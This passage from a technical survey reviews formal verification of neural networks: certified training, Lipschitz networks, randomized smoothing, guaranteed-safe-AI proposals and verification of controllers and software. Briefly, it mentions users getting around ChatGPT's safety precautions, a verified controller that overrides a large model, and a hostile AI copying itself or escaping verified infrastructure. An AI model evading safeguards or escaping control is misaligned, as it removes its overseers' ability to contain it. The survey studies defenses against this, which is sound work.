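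Melis and colleagues' own method, AD-CERT, is similar to MTL-IBP but trains the network to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher". They varied α between 0.05 and 0.0005 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 64 × 64 images in 200 classes. As α fell, standard accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first but then dropped sharply, so the network still needs a small amount of interval training.

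### How much certified training achieves

Ladner and colleagues report results for six MTL-IBP networks used in problems for the 2026 verification competition. CNN-7 is a standard seven-layer convolutional network. For each network, α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images.

| Data and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
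| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 timed out. Some of the images in those tasks may be robust, so certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. At 2/255, the wide network's true robust accuracy could be from 60.28% to 74.61%, so it may be more robust than the narrower one despite its lower certified accuracy.

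Other 2026 results are close to these. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) also used an adversarially trained teacher and reached 81.55% standard and 64.60% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with 79.21% and 65.08% for AD-CERT. On Tiny ImageNet, Kaulen and colleagues raised the certified accuracy of MTL-IBP to 30.67% by tuning its settings more carefully.

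Progress at the larger radius has almost stopped. AD-CERT's 35.84% at 8/255 is the best of these results for ReLU networks, less than four points above what Gowal and colleagues reported in 2018. Kaulen and colleagues got 35.35% from plain IBP by tuning it carefully. They treat differences of up to half a point as insignificant, because repeated training runs vary by about that much. AD-CERT's average lead over earlier ReLU methods on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet is 0.37 points. Published figures are probably also too high, because researchers commonly tune settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, the results were almost always worse.

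The loss of standard accuracy is still large. At 8/255, AD-CERT's teacher had a standard accuracy of 73.55% and an accuracy under attack of 41.99%, but almost none of its robustness was provable. The certified network's standard accuracy was 53.69%, about 20 points lower, and its accuracy under attack was 36.69%, about five points lower. The verifier could prove nearly all of the certified network's robustness.

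### Limiting how fast the output can change

A second approach makes a network certifiable by construction. A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d moves the output by at most L·d. Distance here usually means the l2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, whereas certified training normally uses the l∞ distance, the largest change to any single coordinate.

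Suppose the winning class leads every other class by at least m. The lead shrinks fastest when the winner's score falls and a rival's rises by the same amount. If the output moves by L·d in total, each of the two scores moves by at most L·d/√2, so the lead shrinks by at most √2·L·d. The prediction therefore cannot change within a radius of

m/(√2·L).

With L = 1 and a lead of 0.5, the radius is about 0.35. Brau, Piras and colleagues note in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) that this certificate takes a single forward pass to compute, so it needs no separate verifier.

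A useful value of L is hard to find. Computing L exactly is NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026) notes, so researchers usually multiply the constants of the individual layers, but the product can be far too large. For example, if one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse, the two together change nothing, so their joint constant is 1, but the product is 4. Wong and Kolter found that such layer-by-layer bounds were typically many orders of magnitude worse than their own.

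Designers therefore control each layer during training. Spectral normalisation divides a layer's weights by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch any input, which brings its constant down to 1. The layer may still shrink inputs in other directions, which also shrinks the leads between classes. Orthogonal layers avoid this because they only rotate or reflect their inputs, which preserves every distance. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) explains that software can compute orthogonal weights from unconstrained ones with little extra training time. Many of these networks also replace ReLU because it erases the differences between negative inputs.

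*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled certifiable networks to between one and two billion parameters, whereas the earlier ImageNet network of Gowal and colleagues had eight million. LipNeXt keeps its weights orthogonal at every training step and replaces convolutions with shifts of the image features. On ImageNet at an l2 radius of 1, it improved certified accuracy by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks.

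*LipShiFT* (2025) applies Lipschitz constraints to a vision transformer. Trained with extra images from a generative model, the transformer reached 73.6% standard and 65.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l2 radius of 36/255, the usual one for such networks. Lipschitz networks can also be certified against l∞ changes. Melis and colleagues list SortNet, an architecture designed for this, at 40.39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, well above any of the ReLU networks, but at only 18.18% on Tiny ImageNet.

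### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing can certify networks that are too large or complicated for a verifier. It builds a smoothed classifier around an existing network. This classifier makes many copies of the input, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard guarantee in 2019. If the network gives the winning class with probability at least p under the noise, and p is above ½, the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within an l2 radius of

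σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

The formula comes from the worst case, a network whose decision boundary is flat and at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the input by a distance d then lowers the winning probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, a move of 0.5 lowers it from 0.99 to about 0.91, and a move of 1.16 lowers it to 0.5, where another class can win.

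Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it from samples. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes tests on a ResNet-50 network for ImageNet that used an initial 100 noisy copies of each image, then 10,000 more. The risk level was 0.001, which means each certificate has up to a one in a thousand chance of resting on an overestimate of p. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the lower bound on p is only about 0.9993, which gives a radius of 1.6 at σ = 0.5. Ten times as many copies would raise the radius to only 1.9.

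The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so an attacker may still be able to fool the network when it runs without noise. Smoothing scales to ImageNet because it uses only the network's outputs, and its formula doesn't depend on the network's size or design. However, each certified prediction requires running the network thousands of times. The tests in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* used 500 ImageNet images.

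Smoothing is much weaker against l∞ changes. If an attacker can change each of n input numbers by ε, the l2 distance can reach ε·√n. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 numbers, so an l2 radius of 1.16 guarantees robustness only to changes of about 0.003 per number, which is less than one step of pixel brightness.

The network must also recognise very noisy images. Developers can train it on such images or remove the noise first. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes how to remove the noise with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures. The user picks the point in the model's denoising process that matches σ, cleans each noisy copy with the model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Carlini and colleagues used this method to certify 71% of ImageNet images at an l2 radius of 0.5, without training any new network.

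Later work has looked for better ways to remove the noise. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that extra denoising steps lowered standard accuracy because each step adds randomness. Taking a vote over several denoised versions of each noisy copy raised certified accuracy but lowered standard accuracy. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) instead addresses the diffusion model's errors in estimating the noise, which give the classifier images unlike those it was trained on. Training the classifier to withstand these errors gave the best l2 results at the time on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

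### Comparing the guarantees

| | Certified training | Lipschitz networks | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the certificate covers | The network itself | The network itself | The smoothed classifier |
| Kind of guarantee | Deterministic | Deterministic | Statistical |
| Cost per certificate | Up to 1,000 seconds with a complete verifier | One run of the network | About 10,000 runs |
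| Usual distance | l∞ | l2 | l2 |
| Example of certified accuracy | 66.04%, CIFAR-10, radius 2/255 | 65.2%, CIFAR-10, radius 36/255 | 71%, ImageNet, radius 0.5 |

The two CIFAR-10 figures are almost equal, but they cannot be used to rank the methods because they concern different sets of changes, and neither guarantee implies the other. The l2 guarantee allows a single number in the image to change by up to 36/255, 18 times the l∞ limit. The l∞ guarantee allows all 3,072 numbers to change by 2/255 at once, which is an l2 distance of 0.43, about three times the l2 radius of 0.14.

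## What the proofs cover, and what they offer guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers hope that formal proofs can do much more than certify image classifiers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of highly capable AI systems should have to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety, because tests can miss serious failures. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of release. The paper's co-authors include Clark Barrett, one of the developers of Reluplex, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

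The guarantee would come from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or computes an upper bound on the probability that it fails. Most of the proofs described so far relate a network's inputs to its outputs. With a world model, a proof can relate those inputs and outputs to outcomes, such as whether two aircraft collide.

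The guarantee can also allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved the system safe for n steps, then the real system is safe for those steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 0.001, this bound is 95% for 50 steps and 37% for 1,000.

Dalrymple worked at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which launched the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to develop these components.

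### Writing the harm down

Verifiers already handle many properties besides local robustness. One is monotonicity, which means that a larger input never gives a smaller output:

x ≤ x′ ⇒ f(x) ≤ f(x′).

The small network g from the first section lacks this property, since g(0.5) = 0.5 and g(1) = 0. Ladner and colleagues include monotonicity properties for networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components and for networks that predict how many records a database query will return.

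Monotonicity compares two runs of the same network, so a verifier has to analyse two copies together. Other properties compare two different networks. For example, to show that a compressed network f′ can replace the original f, a verifier could prove that |f(x) − f′(x)| is at most some δ for every x in the region. Bounding each network separately usually gives too loose a bound on the difference. Two identical copies of g always give the same output for the same input, but if the only known bounds on each output are 0 and 0.5, the bound on their difference is 0.5. The verifier PyRAT handles such properties by tracking relations between the copies.

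Before version 2.0, the competition's specification language, VNN-LIB, could not express properties that apply a network more than once. It also lacked trigonometric functions, so the developers of a power-grid benchmark had to build the grid's equations into the network. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, allows nonlinear operations and several networks in one property. Four of the six benchmarks in the competition's extended track exist only in the new version, including one on monotonicity in the aircraft networks.

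A better language does not help when nobody knows how to define the property. No formula over pixels captures "this image shows a car 20 metres ahead". One competition benchmark uses a second network instead. An image generator is given a distance, the second network estimates the distance from the generated image, and the verifier checks that the two numbers are close. If the second network estimates the distance wrongly, the property can hold even though the image shows the wrong distance. Dalrymple and colleagues accept learned components of this kind in specifications, but rank them below specifications that people have fully audited.

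Honesty and harmlessness are even harder to specify, and neither has an accepted formal definition. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person and the world. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. People also disagree about what counts as harm. The same problems arise with a rule against lying.

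Developers could specify something easier to measure, but a measure that usually tracks harm may stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of the goal, so this difficulty is not unique to theirs. They are right, but a guarantee depends more heavily on that statement being right. Even for the aircraft networks, engineers wrote a property and later judged violations of it acceptable.

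Safety is sometimes easier to define for a whole system than for one of its parts. Nobody can write down exactly what it means to recognise a pedestrian in an image, but "the car does not hit anyone" can be defined in terms of positions. Verifying that property requires a model of the car and the road.

### Modelling the surroundings

A controller and the machine it controls form a closed loop, in which the controller's output affects its next input. To verify a closed loop over a given period, a tool starts with the set of all possible initial states. It computes a set that contains every output the controller could produce from those states, then uses it to compute a set that contains every state the system could reach at the next step. It repeats this until the end of the period. If none of the sets of states contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for that period.

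Error accumulates because each enclosure is slightly too large and the next step starts from it. Consider a system that moves from x to x + u at each step, with a network that sets u = −0.5x. The state halves at each step, so if it starts between −1 and 1, it is within about 0.03 of zero after five steps. A tool that bounds x and u separately gets a range of −1.5 to 1.5 after one step, because it allows x = 1 and u = 0.5 together. After five steps, its range is −7.6 to 7.6.

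Better tools track how the control depends on the state. CROWN-Reach, from the α,β-CROWN team, computes linear bounds on the controller and combines them with Taylor models of how the machine moves between the controller's updates. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the remaining error.

In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) applied CROWN-Reach and three other tools to the same 12 closed-loop benchmarks as in 2025. The exercise surveys what the tools can do without ranking them. In one benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's speed. The car ahead starts to brake, and the tools must show that the gap stays above a safe distance of 10 + 1.4v metres for five seconds, where v is the controlled car's speed in metres per second. The gap starts between 79 and 100 metres, and the safe distance is about 52 metres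 at the initial speed of 30 to 30.2 metres per second. The controller acts every 0.1 seconds, which gives 50 steps.

These are small problems with narrow starting conditions. A controller for a simple vehicle has 500 hidden neurons, but the vehicle's starting position can vary by only 0.05 in each direction, and the proof covers ten seconds. One tool, immrax, treats the controllers as if they reacted continuously, although in the benchmarks they act at fixed intervals, so its proofs apply to a slightly different system.

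Another benchmark models an aircraft collision-avoidance system in closed loop, with the system advising the pilot every second whether to climb or descend. The model allows the pilot a choice of actions. After a "clear of conflict" advisory, for example, the pilot may choose any of three accelerations, and the proof has to cover all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues propose the same approach for human behaviour in general. This avoids having to predict exactly what people will do, but if the model allows too many actions, some of them will probably lead to harm and no proof of safety will exist.

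A control certificate avoids the accumulation of errors. It is a function V that assigns a number to every state and provably decreases at each step. In the example above, V = |x| works because V halves at each step from any nonzero starting point. Checking this one step proves that the state stays between −1 and 1 forever. A 2026 competition benchmark uses this method, with a learned V, for a controller that stabilises a simulated drone. The benchmark simplifies the problem by replacing the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them. The proof is about that network and applies to a real drone only if the approximation is good enough.

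Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that this gap between model and reality rules out strong guarantees against most serious AI threats in the near term. Engineers formally verified the software of the Perseverance Mars lander but did not prove that the lander would land safely. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions. Biology is much harder to model. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell, whereas predicting the effects of a new virus might require simulating a human body for years. Such a simulation would also need detailed data about the body's starting state, and Google's map of just one-millionth of a human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes.

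Steve Omohundro, who has proposed provably safe systems with the physicist Max Tegmark, replied in the discussion of Dickson's post that physicists know the fundamental laws governing everyday phenomena and that engineers already have reliable higher-level models. Other participants doubted that anyone could rigorously connect the laws to those models. One pointed out that physicists rely on experiments to choose their approximations, even when modeling how water freezes.

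Another commenter thought Dickson had made the goal harder than it is. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, for example, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. That doesn't require simulating a human body, because the machine could compare each requested sequence with the list. But this gives no protection against dangerous sequences that aren't on the list.

### The size of the network

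The competition's benchmarks include one network with 138 million parameters, but parameter counts say little about difficulty unless we also know how much the input may vary. Ladner and colleagues give these details:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | What may vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone control certificate | 275 | 6 | The state, between two values of V |
| Aircraft networks | 13,000 | 5 | Distance, angles and speeds |
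| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Every input, by up to 1/255 |
| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | The requested distance and four noise values, within small ranges |
| VGGNet-16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | From a single pixel to the whole image |

Each neuron in VGGNet-16's first layer sees a patch of 3 × 3 pixels, so changing one pixel affects at most nine of the layer's 50,176 positions. Neurons at the other positions keep exactly the same value, which leaves the verifier little to approximate in that layer. If every pixel can change, every position can be affected, and the verifier has much more to approximate.

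The vision transformers have only two or three layers and three attention heads, and they classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. The competition's convolutional networks for images of the same size have up to 3.8 million parameters, about 50 times as many as the transformers. Transformers are harder to verify because of attention, the operation that lets each part of the input draw on information from the others.

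Attention computes scores by multiplying pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. When a and b are each between −1 and 1, the tightest linear bounds on the product ab allow it to be −1 at a = b = 0. If a and b are always equal, the product is a square and is never negative, but bounds that treat a and b separately still allow negative values.

A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. With two scores between −1 and 1, each weight can be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.88. If attention uses these weights to average two values that are both 1, the result is always 1, but bounding each weight separately gives a range of 0.24 to 1.76. These errors grow as they pass through further layers. Splitting also helps less than it does with ReLUs, because a ReLU splits into two straight lines, while every piece of an exponential curve is still curved.

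The benchmark's developers also simplified the transformers by replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation, which is standard in transformers, divides by a quantity computed from the current input, whereas batch normalisation uses fixed numbers after training and is therefore linear. Even so, more than a third of the problems were too hard for α,β-CROWN. The developers had left out images that simple bounds could verify, so the set is harder than a random sample.

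Language models are much larger. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than two million times as many as the larger vision transformer. The competition's sentence-classification benchmark avoids the size problem by using a network with 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. A separate language model first converts each sentence into those 30 numbers, and the proof doesn't cover that model.

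BEAVER, a 2025 verifier, gives guarantees about full language models, but only for one prompt at a time, so a result does not apply to the same question in different words. It checks rules that a partial answer can break irreversibly, such as never printing an email address. It explores the tree of possible answers and adds up the probabilities the model assigns them. Finished answers that obey the rule give a lower bound on the probability of compliance, and branches that have already broken it reduce the upper bound. Unexplored branches account for the gap between the two bounds.

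Another idea is to shorten proofs by first working out how a network does its task. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on small transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers. Checking every input proves a model's exact accuracy, but the number of inputs grows exponentially with the length of the list. The researchers instead used their understanding of the attention mechanism to cover many inputs at once. They tested 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. More accurate explanations of the network gave tighter bounds for proofs of similar length. However, each explanation left small, apparently random errors in the weights unexplained. The worst-case effects of these errors added up, and a larger model would have many more such errors.

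### Cheaper proofs about software

Agrawal and Gross also worked on a much larger set of proofs about ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude models proved security properties of compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026) puts the total at 180 million lines in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*.

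The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test program passes data to a library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions for inputs under 64 megabytes, within a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to find crashes. According to OpenNET's 2026 report, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that such testing had missed.

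This is a major advance in proving things about code, but three differences prevent it from carrying over to learned weights. First, "the program must not crash" is a useful property to prove for almost any program, whereas a language model can run without crashing and still give a dishonest answer. Second, code has a structure that proofs can exploit. If a loop always keeps its position within the length of a buffer, one short argument covers inputs of any length. Learned weights rarely offer such a rule, so a verifier has to compute bounds and split the problem into cases. Third, a programmer can often fix a bug by changing a few lines, but removing a counterexample from a network usually means retraining it, which can change its behaviour elsewhere and invalidate earlier proofs.

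Making proofs easier to produce also leaves the other parts of the proposal unsolved. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as AI takes over proving, specifications and models become the bottleneck. Dickson made a similar point in 2024, expecting AI to help with proofs but not with modelling until superintelligence arrived. Omohundro was more optimistic and cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. The software proofs support that optimism about proving, but they don't show that AI can build adequate models of biology or society.

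Formal verification's nearest use in AI safety may be protecting the computers that run AI. RAND's *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) examines whether formal methods could make that infrastructure meaningfully more secure. Omohundro also said he focuses on this, and he hopes provably secure hardware could limit an AI system's access to computing power and its ability to copy itself.

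### Designing systems that can be verified

Omohundro's main reply to Dickson was that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. An untrusted AI could produce a program or a machine design together with a proof that it meets a specification. A small trusted program would check the proof, and nobody would need to know how the AI found it.

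Tegmark suggests going further and replacing the network itself. In *Provably Safe AI*, he describes what he calls a toy example, in which an automated system studied a network trained to add numbers and wrote Python code for the algorithm the network had learned. This led to a proof that the code adds any numbers correctly. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this approach among its research directions and illustrates its limits with the example of a physicist, who can usually write down an algorithm for steering a rocket but not the one their brain uses to recognise their mother. Much of what makes large models useful may be similarly hard to write down.

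Developers could instead leave the large model unverified and prove properties of a small controller that can override its actions. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues describe monitors that check whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system that takes over if they don't. The backup has to satisfy only a smaller set of core safety rules. Current verifiers are well suited to this approach because the closed-loop benchmarks already involve controllers of this size. The proof also remains valid when developers replace the large model, as long as every action still has to pass through the controller.

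However, the controller needs a precise rule. It can keep a car at a safe distance, but nobody can give it an equally precise rule for avoiding harmful advice. A commenter on Dickson's post noted that even for software, we can prove that a program has no memory errors, but not that its normal requests will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database. Such a proof would need a description of every system the program might affect.

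Users would also need to know that the proof describes the system they are using. Dickson points out that a buyer cannot easily confirm that a machine matches its verified design, and that someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot check which system is answering. Dalrymple and colleagues propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys. That could help with machines inside the verified infrastructure, but a hostile AI might build other machines outside it. Omohundro agreed that this possibility could be a huge problem and expected the greatest risk to come before all AI systems run on proven infrastructure.
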